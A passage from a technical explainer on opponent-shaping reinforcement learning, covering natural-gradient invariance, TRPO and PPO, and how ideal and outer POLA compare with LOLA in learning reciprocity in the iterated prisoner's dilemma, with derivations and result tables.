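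$$\Delta z=-\alpha\,J\,(J^TF_zJ)^{-1}J^T\,\nabla_zL=-\alpha\,F_z^{-1}\nabla_zL.$$

*J* has dropped out, and the preconditioner *JJ*ᵀ has given way to *F_z*⁻¹, which depends only on the policy and the state weights.

In the example, the gradient is *kp*(1 − *p*) and the Fisher matrix is the single number *k*²*p*(1 − *p*). A step of size 1 therefore moves θ by −1/*k* and the logit by −1, which gives *p* = 0.269 for every *k*.

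This does not make every parameterization learn like a plain table with ordinary gradient steps. At *p* = 0.99, *F_z*⁻¹ multiplies the logit gradient by about 101, so an agent that is nearly certain of an action can change its policy much faster than under ordinary gradient descent.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) compares the Fisher matrix with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives that Newton's method uses. The Hessian generally can't replace the Fisher matrix here, because a non-linear change of parameters adds a term to it that comes from the curvature of the conversion between the old and new parameters.

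### Why small steps matter

Martens showed that a natural-gradient step of any size is exactly invariant when one set of parameters is a linear function of the other, plus a constant. This covers the mixed table, whose logits are a fixed matrix times its entries. So if two naive learners used the natural gradient, one on the plain table and one on the mixed table, their policies would stay identical.

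For non-linear conversions, the invariance is only approximate. Suppose the agent stores *p* directly instead of a logit. At *p* = 0.5, its gradient is 1 and its Fisher matrix is 4, so a natural-gradient step of size 1 takes *p* to 0.250, whereas an agent that stores a logit reaches 0.269. With a step of size 3, the agent that stores *p* would reach −0.25, which isn't a valid probability.

The table compares the updates at two step sizes. For the proximal update, a step size of 0.1 means a penalty weight of 10.

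| Update, starting from *p* = 0.5 | Step size 1 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, *k* = 1 | 0.438 | 0.494 |
| Gradient, *k* = 3 | 0.095 | 0.444 |
| KL-proximal, any storage | 0.293 | 0.475 |
| Natural gradient, logit with any *k* | 0.269 | 0.475 |
| Natural gradient, *p* stored directly | 0.250 | 0.475 |

Shrinking the step makes the natural-gradient rows match each other and the proximal update. But with ordinary gradient descent, the agent with *k* = 3 still moves about nine times as far as the agent with *k* = 1.

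The remaining error arises because the natural gradient corrects only the direction of a step, and the agent then moves in a straight line through its own parameters. A straight line in probabilities is a curve in logits, so an agent that uses probabilities and one that uses logits can start in the same direction and end up with different policies. Song, Song and Ermon (2018), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, describe the usual update as Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a differential equation in discrete steps. The equation is invariant to parameterization, but the steps stray from its solution. They note that practitioners often use learning rates near 1, where this error can matter.

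An exactly invariant step would move along a geodesic, the shortest path in the geometry that the Fisher matrix defines. In the example, it gives *p* = 0.260 whichever parameter the agent stores. Geodesics are intractable for most models, so Song and colleagues add a correction for their curvature. The error then shrinks with the square of the step size instead of in proportion to it. In their experiments, the correction sped up both neural-network training and reinforcement learning.

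Networks usually have more parameters than the policy has logits, so many parameter changes leave the policy unchanged and *F* has no inverse. In *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) proved that a generalised inverse still gives the right direction of policy change wherever the parameters can move the policy in every available direction. Where they can't, the policy changes only by the part of the step that the parameters can produce.

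They also proved that no update direction, except never moving, can be the same under every smooth parameterization. Their proof writes a parameter as the cube of another. If an agent stores its logit as θ³ and starts at θ = 0, small changes in θ have no first-order effect on the policy, so the natural gradient leaves the agent at *p* = 0.5. The KL-proximal problem still has its minimum at *p* = 0.293, but an agent searching for it by gradient steps from θ = 0 would also stay at 0.5.

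### TRPO and PPO

Two widely used reinforcement-learning methods grew out of these ideas. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the derivation of the first, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO's theory starts from an update that maximizes an estimate of the return minus a KL penalty, which is a proximal update in policy space. In practice, TRPO replaces the penalty with an upper limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies.

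TRPO then approximates the solution to this constrained problem with a natural-gradient step. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes, TRPO uses an iterative solver to find the step's direction without inverting *F*. It measures the actual KL divergence on the collected data and shortens the step until the divergence is within the limit and the estimated return improves.

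This keeps the natural gradient's direction and limits the step by the KL divergence between the policies. But the endpoint still depends somewhat on the parameterization, and shortening rejected steps can make the difference larger. Suppose the KL limit in the example is 0.094, for which the exact solution is again *p* = 0.293. An agent that stores a logit proposes 0.296, which has a divergence of 0.091, so it accepts the step. An agent that stores *p* proposes 0.283, which has a divergence of 0.104 and is rejected. If the agent halves rejected steps, it ends at 0.392. A smaller limit wouldn't prevent this, because from *p* = 0.5 the second agent's full step always slightly exceeds the limit and the first agent's never does.

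Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps less of the invariance to parameterization. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as an unconstrained objective that heuristically discourages large policy updates. *GPG* (2025) explains that the common version limits the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved too far in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement.

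The ratio is a property of policies, but PPO optimises the objective with ordinary gradient steps, and nothing pulls the policy back if a step overshoots. Suppose the ratio limits are 0.8 and 1.2, so that the example agent gains nothing from going below *p* = 0.4. With steps of size 1, the agent with *k* = 1 moves to 0.438, then to 0.378, and stops, while the agent with *k* = 3 moves to 0.095 in one step and stays there.

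PPO also has a version with a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the old one. Zhao and colleagues describe their sampled method as most closely related to this version and to TRPO. Any proximal update solved by gradient steps approaches invariance to the policy's parameterization only as the steps approach the minimum.

### What a natural-gradient LOLA would need

Correcting only the agent's own step leaves the opponent's preconditioner *M*₂ in the shaping term. The imagined opponent would therefore also have to take a natural-gradient step, which replaces *M*₂ with the inverse of the opponent's Fisher matrix in logits.

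For the two coin-flipping agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping pull with ordinary imagined steps was 0.48η*k*². If each state has a weight of 1, the opponent's inverse Fisher matrix is 4 in every state, and the pull becomes about 1.9η for every *k*. At η = 0.5, this exceeds the immediate pull of 0.5 towards defection, so agent 1 moves towards rewarding cooperation whether the opponent has *k* = 1 or *k* = 2.

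Agent 1 has to correct the opponent's imagined step before differentiating through it. In the expansion by Letcher and colleagues, that step contributes two terms to agent 1's update, and correcting the step itself fixes both. If the opponent's Fisher matrix weights states by how often play visits them, the matrix depends on agent 1's policy, so agent 1 also has to differentiate through the matrix. Weighting all states equally avoids this.

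No published method appears to make both corrections in LOLA. The closest is trust region competitive policy optimization, introduced in *Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020). The paper's basic method approximates the game around the current policies, including how each player's change affects the value of the other's, and updates both players to the Nash equilibrium of that approximation. When the solution is expanded as a series, the first term alone gives ordinary gradient learning, and the first two terms together give LOLA. The trust-region version adds a KL limit on how much the two players together may change the distribution of play. In a simulated soccer game, it won 85% of matches against a trust-region learner that ignored the interaction between the players' changes.

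This method combines opponent awareness with a distance between policies, but only for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players can't both gain by cooperating in these games, so we can't tell from the results whether the method would find reciprocity. *Competitive Mirror Descent* (2020) also replaces the Euclidean distance in a competitive update with a general family of distances that includes the KL divergence. It measures distance between the variables the players optimise, so it would compare policies if those variables were action probabilities, but not if they were network weights.

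*Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) addresses the Jacobian more directly. It studies players who control network weights but whose losses depend only on the networks' outputs. Each player multiplies its gradient by the generalised inverse of *J*ᵀ*J*, so its outputs move, to first order, as if it were adjusting them directly. If the outputs were logits, this would make a network behave like the plain table for small steps. In a congestion game with 30 players, each with five parameters, ordinary gradient descent failed to reach equilibrium, but the corrected method converged.

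But these players are naive learners, and the strongest guarantees of Sakos and colleagues assume a game with a unique equilibrium. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has at least two, tit-for-tat and permanent defection, and LOLA is meant to influence which one the agents reach. *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (2024) extends this work by using any optimiser to make sufficient progress on a surrogate loss at each update. This is closer to solving a proximal problem than to applying a single correction, but the method doesn't involve opponent shaping either.

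Zhao and colleagues instead used proximal updates for both the agent's own step and the step it predicts its opponent will take.

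## What does ideal POLA compute, and when is it invariant?

Ideal POLA is the exact form of this double proximal update. Zhao and colleagues define it by two minimisation problems, one inside the other. Agent 1 chooses its new parameters by solving

$$\theta^{1\prime}=\arg\min_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}}\Big[L^1\big(\pi_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}},\,\pi_{\theta^{2\prime}(\theta^{1\prime\prime})}\big)+\beta_{\text{out}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}}\big)\Big],$$

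and it predicts the opponent's response to each candidate by solving

$$\theta^{2\prime}(\theta^{1\prime\prime})=\arg\min_{\theta^{2\prime\prime}}\Big[L^2\big(\pi_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}},\,\pi_{\theta^{2\prime\prime}}\big)+\beta_{\text{in}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^2}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^{2\prime\prime}}\big)\Big].$$

Here π_θ is the policy that the parameters θ encode, and *D* is a divergence between policies, such as the KL divergence. Double primes mark candidates and single primes mark solutions.

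Agent 1 picks the policy that minimizes its loss after the opponent has responded, plus β_out times the distance from its old policy. The imagined opponent takes agent 1's candidate policy as given and picks the policy that minimizes its own loss plus β_in times the distance from its own old policy.

Each candidate policy for agent 1 has its own inner problem, so comparing a thousand candidates requires predicting a thousand responses. This is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues use algorithms that approximate ideal POLA.

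### What the two penalties do

β_out controls how far agent 1 moves. If it is very large, agent 1 barely changes its policy. If it is close to zero, agent 1 jumps to whichever policy draws the most profitable response, however different that is from its old one.

β_in controls how much the imagined opponent responds. Take two agents that flip a coin in every state of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with *f* = 4/3 and γ = 0.96, and let *D* be the KL divergence averaged equally over the five states. If agent 1 considers remaining a coin-flipper, solving the inner problem gives these probabilities of cooperation for the imagined opponent:

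| β_in | After its own cooperation | After its own defection | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The opponent's cooperation falls most after its own defections because those states occur more often as it defects more, while the penalty weights every state equally.

As β_in grows without limit, the imagined opponent stops responding, and agent 1 becomes a naive learner with a proximal step. As β_in approaches zero, the opponent jumps to its best response, which rewards extortion. An opponent that always plays a best response will cooperate in every round if agent 1 cooperates with probability just over 0.52 after the opponent cooperates and never cooperates otherwise. Agent 1 then earns about 0.49 per round and the opponent about 0.01, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 0.33. Meulemans and colleagues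 saw LOLA agents attempt extortion too when the agents looked many steps ahead. Fair reciprocity therefore depends on an opponent that responds only partly.

### The invariance theorem

An update rule *u* takes both agents' parameters and returns new parameters for agent 1. Zhao and colleagues call it invariant to policy parameterization when the following holds for all parameter vectors:

$$\pi_{\theta^{1a}}=\pi_{\theta^{1b}}\ \text{ and }\ \pi_{\theta^{2a}}=\pi_{\theta^{2b}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_{u(\theta^{1a},\theta^{2a})}=\pi_{u(\theta^{1b},\theta^{2b})}.$$

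Two policies are equal when they give the same action probabilities in every state. The parameters may differ after an update, as long as the updated policies are equal.

The proof that ideal POLA has this property starts with the inner optimization problem and then moves to the outer one. Suppose the old policies are equal in versions *a* and *b*.

1. Fix any candidate policy for agent 1. The inner objective contains agent 2's loss, which depends only on the two candidate policies, and a divergence from agent 2's old policy, which is the same in both versions. The two inner objectives are therefore the same function of agent 2's candidate policy.
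2. The same function has the same minimiser, so the predicted response is the same policy in both versions. This holds for every candidate that agent 1 might consider.
3. The outer objective contains agent 1's loss against that response and a divergence from agent 1's old policy. Both are the same in the two versions, so the outer objectives are equal too.
4. Their minimisers are therefore equal, and agent 1 ends up with the same new policy.

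Any update built entirely from functions of policies is invariant to how the policies are parameterized, if its minimisers are unique. The argument doesn't depend on the KL divergence or the prisoner's dilemma.

### LOLA as an approximation

LOLA is ideal POLA with each loss replaced by a linear approximation and each divergence by a squared distance between parameter vectors.

In the inner problem, hold agent 1's candidate fixed and replace *L*² with its linear approximation around θ². Replace the divergence with ‖θ²″ − θ²‖² and set β_in = 1/(2η). The solution is an ordinary gradient step,

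$$\theta^{2\prime}=\theta^2-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^{1\prime\prime},\theta^2).$$

Agent 1's loss against this response is now a function of θ¹″ alone. Replace that function with its linear approximation around θ¹, use a squared parameter distance again, and set β_out = 1/(2α). The solution is

$$\theta^{1\prime}=\theta^1-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}L^1\big(\theta^1,\;\theta^2-\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big).$$

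This is the direct form of the LOLA update, not the linearised version from 2017.

The derivation also shows which replacements cause the sensitivity to parameterization. The plain and mixed tables are linear functions of each other, so a linear approximation is the same in both, and restoring the divergence would be enough to restore invariance. Networks are non-linear functions of their weights, so a loss that is linear in one network's weights generally isn't linear in another's. For networks, invariance also requires the exact losses.

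### Whether the minimiser is unique

The theorem assumes that each problem has a unique minimiser, and Zhao and colleagues state this in terms of parameters. Ordinary networks violate the assumption because permuting their weights can give a different parameter vector with the same policy, and so the same objective value.

Zhao and colleagues concede that the minimiser may not be unique, but say that this causes no trouble in practice because their algorithms take gradient steps instead of solving the problem exactly. A cleaner fix is to require a unique minimising policy instead of a unique parameter vector. The proof still works because each step involves only policies. If several parameter vectors encode the minimising policy, any of them can be used.

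The definition needs a similar correction. As written, it compares parameter vectors under a single parameterization. In the plain table, equal policies have equal parameters, so every deterministic update rule, including LOLA, satisfies the definition. The same is true of the mixed table on its own. To describe LOLA's failure, the definition must allow versions *a* and *b* to use different parameterizations. The proof covers this wider case if both parameterizations can produce the same set of policies.

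The minimising policies may not be unique either. Suppose two agents choose between two meeting places, and each gets 1 if they choose the same place and −1 if they don't. Both start by choosing each place with probability 0.5, and both penalty weights are 1. Agent 1's outer problem accounts for agent 2's response, which is to favour whichever place agent 1 favours. This problem has two equally good solutions, choosing the first place with probability 0.76 or 0.24. The policies don't determine which solution agent 1 takes, so two agents with equal policies could take different ones.

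Starting slightly to one side of 0.5 breaks the tie, but the update then depends heavily on which side. An agent that starts at 0.51 moves to about 0.76, and one that starts at 0.49 moves to about 0.24. The theorem guarantees equal updates for equal policies, but it doesn't limit how much the updates can differ for policies that are close. This matters for any agent that has to estimate its opponent's policy from observed actions.

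For tabular policies, a large enough penalty rules out such ties. As a function of the action probabilities, the KL divergence in each state has a second derivative of at least 1, and the losses have bounded curvature when γ is below 1. So once β times each state's weight exceeds the greatest downward curvature of the loss, the whole objective is strictly convex and has a single minimum.

This guarantee holds only if the penalty gives every state some weight. If it weights states by how often play visits them, a state that play never reaches affects neither the loss nor the penalty, so every behaviour there is equally good. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that play visits every state with non-zero probability, as it does when policies are random enough.

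### What the update still depends on

Ideal POLA's updates can still differ between two agents that can represent different sets of policies. An agent with a single parameter that sets the same logit in every state can choose each action with probability 1/2, just like an agent with a table that has a separate logit for each state, but it can't reciprocate. If ideal POLA moves the table agent to a reciprocal policy, the two agents' policies will differ after one update. Restricting the opponent in the same way would change the responses that agent 1 predicts, and therefore agent 1's own update.

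*A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning* (Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for single learners. The learner's objective doesn't depend on how it stores the policy, but the parameterization fixes the set of available policies and so influences the final one. With a complicated network, that set can also be non-convex, so two quite different policies in it might be equally good even when a table would have a single best policy.

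Even between agents that can represent the same policies, ideal POLA is a family of updates that depend on the chosen divergence and the weight given to each state. The two directions of the KL divergence, for example, give different updates. To see the effect of the weights, consider two coin-flippers with γ = 0.96. The start accounts for 4% of discounted visits, and each of the other four states for 24%. If the penalty weights states by visits instead of equally, the penalty for changing the first move is a fifth as large.

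The difference grows as the agents learn, because the visit-weighted penalty is almost zero when agents that nearly always cooperate change their response to a defection. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the visit-weighted penalty in methods such as TRPO and PPO as a choice of geometry, in which distance depends on how often an agent takes each action in each state over the long run. Equal weights give a different geometry, and the theorem provides no reason to prefer either.

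The scale of the payoffs also matters, because the penalty doesn't grow with them. If all payoffs double, both β values must double to keep the same update. At γ = 0.96, measuring the loss per round instead of as a discounted total divides it by 25, so β must be divided by 25 too.

Lee and colleagues had to make such a correction when they entered a version of POLA in tournaments. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs from 0 to 5, a range five times as wide as in the contribution game at *f* = 4/3, so they raised the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.5. In their version, the imagined opponent takes an ordinary gradient step, and they cut its size from 5 to 1 for the same reason.

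### Invariance does not imply cooperation

By the theorem, agents with equal policies get equal updates, but invariance doesn't determine where those updates lead. For example, a rule that never changes any policy is invariant, and so is a rule that replaces every policy with permanent defection.

Ideal POLA itself can be invariant and still push agents towards defection. Return to the two coin-flippers, and let agent 1 compare two candidates. The reciprocal candidate cooperates with probability 0.8 after the opponent cooperates and 0.2 after it defects. The defecting candidate cooperates with probability 0.2 in all four of those states. Both keep the first move at 0.5. Each candidate moves four probabilities by 0.3, so both have exactly the same divergence from the old policy, and β_out can't affect which one agent 1 prefers. The table gives agent 1's discounted return after the opponent's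 predicted response:

| β_in | Reciprocal candidate | Defecting candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 8.0 | −1.2 |

At β_in = 100, the opponent hardly responds, and agent 1 does better by defecting. At β_in = 10, the opponent responds to the defecting candidate by cooperating much less, and agent 1 does better by reciprocating. Each row is the same for every parameterization that can represent the policies involved.

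These are only two of the possible candidates, but the slope of the loss at the coin-flipping policy supports the same conclusion. To first order, the shaping pull is 9.6/β_in and the immediate pull towards defection is 0.5, so the two are equal when β_in is about 19. With β_in = 100 and a large β_out, the first ideal POLA update lowers cooperation in all five states, and the update is the same for tables and networks.

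The cooperation has to come from the shaping term. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) treats shaping in general as influence on the opponent's internal state. In LOLA, that state is the opponent's parameter vector. Ideal POLA fits this description if the state is taken to be the opponent's policy.

Differentiating the inner problem shows what this does to the shaping term. At the predicted response, the inner objective has zero slope. If agent 1's candidate changes slightly, the response has to shift just enough to keep the slope at zero. In logits, the gradient of agent 1's loss after the response is therefore

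$$\nabla_1L^1-\frac{\partial^2L^2}{\partial z^1\,\partial z^2}\Big[\nabla_2^2L^2+\beta_{\text{in}}\nabla_2^2D\Big]^{-1}\nabla_2L^1 .$$

This has the same form as LOLA's gradient, with the inverse matrix in place of the opponent's preconditioner *M*₂. The matrix depends only on the policies, the payoffs and the chosen divergence. When β_in is large, the inverse matrix approaches the inverse Fisher matrix divided by β_in, so the imagined opponent takes a natural-gradient step.

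Without the shaping term, the update would still be invariant. For example, an agent could solve the inner problem once, treat the predicted response as fixed, and then solve its own proximal problem against it. This rule would be invariant because every part of it depends only on policies. But it would be a proximal version of LookAhead, which anticipates the opponent's next step without trying to influence it, and Zhao and colleagues note that LookAhead leads to unconditional defection.

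In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) studied competitive gradient descent, which moves both agents to the equilibrium of a local approximation of the game. They proved that in general games the method's series expansion gives LookAhead and its higher-order versions, contrary to an earlier claim that it gives LOLA. In their experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the method led to mutual defection.

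A shaping term isn't sufficient either, since LOLA has one on the mixed table. The geometry of the penalty also has to suit the game. For outer POLA, the approximation that gives the opponent an ordinary gradient step, Zhao and colleagues chose a KL divergence averaged equally over states because it is the closest analogue of squared distance on a table. Near a coin-flipping policy, the resemblance is exact to second order:

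$$D\approx\frac{1}{40}\sum_s(\Delta z_s)^2 .$$

This is the squared distance between plain-table entries, up to a constant. For small steps from there, ideal POLA moves in the same direction as LOLA on the plain table with η = 20/β_in, whatever parameterization the agents use. LOLA learns tit-for-tat on that table when η is large enough, so we have good reason to expect ideal POLA to learn reciprocity with a suitable β_in. The match weakens as policies become more deterministic, because the same change in logits then produces a smaller KL divergence.

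A poorly chosen divergence can also make POLA invariant while giving every agent a bad geometry. One example is the squared distance between two policies' mixed-table entries. Each policy has exactly one set of these entries, so the distance is a function of the two policies, and it is zero only when they are equal. It therefore meets the theorem's requirements for a divergence. But for small steps, it would make every agent learn as LOLA does on the mixed table, including agents that store their policies in plain tables.

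Reciprocity may not be desirable. Zhao and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms that learned reciprocity would in effect collude, and that POLA could learn such behaviour in a way that is invariant to parameterization.

### An opponent that does not shape back

The imagined opponent in the inner problem doesn't consider how its own change will affect what agent 1 learns next. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes LOLA and its variants as assuming that the opponent is a naive learner. Ideal POLA keeps that assumption, but its naive learner takes a proximal step instead of a gradient step.

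This makes the prediction inaccurate against two important kinds of opponent. One is an ordinary gradient learner. Its next step depends on how its policy is parameterized, so a LOLA agent given the opponent's parameters and learning rate predicts that step correctly. Ideal POLA predicts the same response for every parameterization, which can't be right for all of them. LOLA's dependence on *M*₂ reflects accurate information about this opponent, which ideal POLA discards.

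The other agent also uses POLA, so it is shaping too. Willi and colleagues call the corresponding behaviour in LOLA "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt to the other's influence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that POLA has the same mismatch that COLA tries to remove from LOLA, between the update each agent predicts and the one the other agent makes. Their extension of POLA to more than two agents also has this mismatch, because each imagined opponent responds to agent 1's candidate policy while treating all the others' policies as unchanged.

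The table of candidates shows how large the resulting error can be. At β_in = 1, agent 1 expects a return of 8.0 from the reciprocal candidate because it predicts that the other agent will respond by cooperating much more. If both agents adopt that candidate at the same time, neither makes the predicted response, and each still cooperates in half of all rounds and earns 4.2. At β_in = 10, the predicted return is 4.6, which is much closer to what each would actually earn.

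## How does outer POLA work, and does it restore reciprocity in the simple dilemma?

Outer POLA, the simplest approximation to ideal POLA that Zhao and colleagues tested, replaces the opponent's proximal problem with one ordinary gradient step, as in LOLA. Agent 1 still solves a proximal problem for its own policy:

$$\theta^{1\prime}=\arg\min_{\theta^{1\prime\prime}}\Big[L^1\big(\theta^{1\prime\prime},\;\theta^2-\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^{1\prime\prime},\theta^2)\big)+\frac{\beta_{\text{out}}}{5}\sum_s D\big(p_s\,\|\,p_s''\big)\Big].$$

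Here *p*ₛ is agent 1's old probability of cooperating in state *s*, *p*ₛ″ is the candidate's probability, and *D* is the KL divergence. The sum weights all five states equally, even those that rarely occur in play. The first part of the bracket, agent 1's loss after the imagined step, is the shaped loss that LOLA also uses.

### The loop

This problem has no closed-form solution either, so agent 1 approaches the minimum by gradient steps:

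1. Copy agent 1's parameters. The copy is the candidate.
2. Copy the opponent's parameters and move that copy one gradient step down the opponent's loss, with agent 1 playing the candidate.
3. Compute agent 1's loss against the moved opponent and add the penalty for the candidate's distance from the old policy. Take a gradient step on the total, differentiating through the opponent's step.
4. Discard the moved opponent and go back to step 2, until the candidate stops changing.

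The imagined opponent starts from its real parameters θ² on every pass, so it never moves more than one gradient step from them, even if agent 1 makes thousands of passes.

The first pass is exactly a LOLA update. The candidate still equals the old policy at that point, so the penalty has zero slope and only the shaped loss contributes to the gradient. LOLA stops there, while outer POLA continues until the shaped loss and the penalty balance. In the logit of state *s*, the slope of the penalty is

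$$\frac{\beta_{\text{out}}}{5}\,(p_s''-p_s).$$

The penalty's pull on a logit grows as the candidate moves away from the old policy, but it can never exceed β_out/5, because two probabilities differ by at most 1. If the shaped loss pulls harder than that on some logit, the candidate keeps moving until the probability is close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid flattens out and weakens the loss's pull.

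As long as the loop reaches the same minimum, the size of agent 1's gradient steps affects only how quickly and stably it converges, so Zhao and colleagues tuned that size less than the other settings. Because of the loop, each update takes much more computation than LOLA's single pass. The version of POLA used in Lee and colleagues' tournaments could take up to 5,000 proximal steps per update. This is practical with exact losses and five-state policies, and most of Zhao and colleagues' runs took minutes on ordinary processors.

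### What the approximation gives up

Agent 1's own parameterization no longer affects the exact solution. The shaped loss and the penalty depend on agent 1 only through its policy, so a plain table and a mixed table have the same minimum. This would be true even without the penalty, provided the loop reached a unique minimum.

The opponent's parameterization still matters because its imagined step is taken in parameters, so the opponent's preconditioner *M*₂ scales that step just as in LOLA. In the earlier example of two coin-flippers with η = 0.5, agent 1's first pass therefore still moves towards defection if the opponent stores its logits directly (*k* = 1), but towards rewarding cooperation if it stores each logit as twice a parameter (*k* = 2).

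The settings in the published experiments also depend on the parameterization. Silent-Zebra's code for *Proximal Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness (POLA)* lists a separately tuned η for each one. At *f* = 1.33, η is 5 for the plain table, 0.4 for the mixed table and 0.25 for the network. Under ideal POLA, a single β_in could work for all three.

Some of this tuning just compensates for scale. On the first pass against a coin-flipper at *f* = 4/3, the changes in the imagined opponent's logits are:

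| State | Plain table, η = 5 | Mixed table, η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DD, DC, CC | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| CD | −2.5 | +1.1 |
| Start | −0.4 | −2.2 |

In three states, the tuned steps are nearly the same size. In CD, they have opposite signs, so no choice of η can make them agree. An agent expects a mixed-table opponent to become more forgiving after being exploited, and a plain-table opponent to become less forgiving.

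### Where the updates come to rest

Outer POLA and LOLA have the same resting points for the same η and the same parameterization of the opponent. Suppose outer POLA leaves agent 1's policy unchanged. The candidate then equals the old policy, the slope of the penalty is zero, and the remaining condition is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}L^1\big(\theta^1,\;\theta^2-\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big)=0.$$

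This is also the condition for LOLA's update to be zero. Conversely, if the condition holds at the old policy, outer POLA's loop starts with a zero gradient and stops immediately.

An exact minimiser could move agent 1 away from a point with zero gradient, since that point might be a maximum of the shaped loss, or a local minimum with a lower one elsewhere. The equivalence therefore holds only for first-order conditions and for the loop as Zhao and colleagues run it.

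Outer POLA therefore inherits the faults of LOLA's resting points. In the earlier tandem bicycle example, with a penalty on each rider's squared change in force and η = 0.05, outer POLA riders settle at a total force of 1.12 if both have *k* = 1 and 2.11 if both have *k* = 2, while naive riders settle at 1 in both cases. Outer POLA uses the direct form of the shaped loss, which gives slightly different numbers from the linearised version. Willi and colleagues note that earlier work had suggested such failures occur partly because LOLA models the other agent as a naive learner, which outer POLA also does.

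In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition rules out very little. On both the plain and the mixed table, tit-for-tat and permanent defection satisfy it in the limit as their probabilities approach 0 and 1, because the sigmoid flattens there. LOLA therefore fails on the mixed table because it does not reach tit-for-tat from a random start, and outer POLA can help only by taking a different path.

Outer POLA's path differs from LOLA's for two reasons. First, it recalculates the gradient after every small step. The mixed table ties four logits together, so a LOLA step that starts as a push towards defection lowers all four at once. Outer POLA's loop passes through the same distorted directions but can correct them along the way. Second, the real opponent doesn't update until agent 1 has finished its loop. If LOLA took small steps, the real opponent would update after each one and might already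 be defecting by the time agent 1 had corrected its course.

### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues compared outer POLA, LOLA and naive learning in the contribution game with one step of memory. They used exact losses and started every policy near 0.5 in all states. Both agents used the plain table, the mixed table or a neural network. The cooperation factor *f* ranged from below 1 to 1.6, and they ran each combination 20 times.

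They counted a run as finding tit-for-tat if it met two conditions:

- The agents' average reward exceeded 80% of the social optimum, which is what two unconditional cooperators would earn.
- Both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected.

The second condition excludes unconditional cooperators. Zhao and colleagues call the thresholds somewhat arbitrary and give the average policies so that readers can judge the results without relying on the thresholds.

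For *f* below 1, even two cooperators lose money, so defecting is correct, and every method learned to do it. For *f* above 1, naive learning never found tit-for-tat. LOLA always found it on the plain table but failed with networks at the lower factors, and Silent-Zebra reports finding no settings that succeeded even once at 1.25 or below. On the mixed table, LOLA never succeeded. Outer POLA found tit-for-tat with both plain tables and networks, and kept most of its success rate on the mixed table. Lee and colleagues have since reproduced these results.

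The average policies show how large the improvement is. The table gives probabilities of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs and both agents, with each agent's own last action written first:

| *f* | Parameterization | Method | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | Plain table | LOLA | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | | Outer POLA | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
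| | Network | LOLA | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| | | Outer POLA | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| | Mixed table | LOLA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | | Outer POLA | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | Plain table | LOLA | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | | Outer POLA | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| | Network | LOLA | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | | Outer POLA | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
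| | Mixed table | LOLA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | | Outer POLA | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

With networks at *f* = 1.33, cooperation after mutual cooperation rises from 0.41 under LOLA to 0.99 under outer POLA. On the mixed table it rises from 0.00 to 1.00. On the plain table, where LOLA already works, outer POLA's policies are a little further from tit-for-tat than LOLA's.

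Outer POLA is weakest on the mixed table at *f* = 1.1. Agents there continue mutual cooperation with an average probability of 0.87, but an agent that has defected on a cooperator returns to cooperation only 29% of the time. Two copies of this average policy would stay in mutual cooperation for about four rounds before one of them defected, and would seldom get back to it. In the actual runs, some pairs probably cooperated and others didn't. Reciprocity is also hardest to learn at this factor, because lower factors require a higher degree of reciprocity to make cooperation worthwhile (about 0.85 at *f* = 1.1, with discounting). From *f* = 1.25 upwards, outer POLA's mixed-table agents continue mutual cooperation with an average probability of 1.00.

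### How far to trust the comparison

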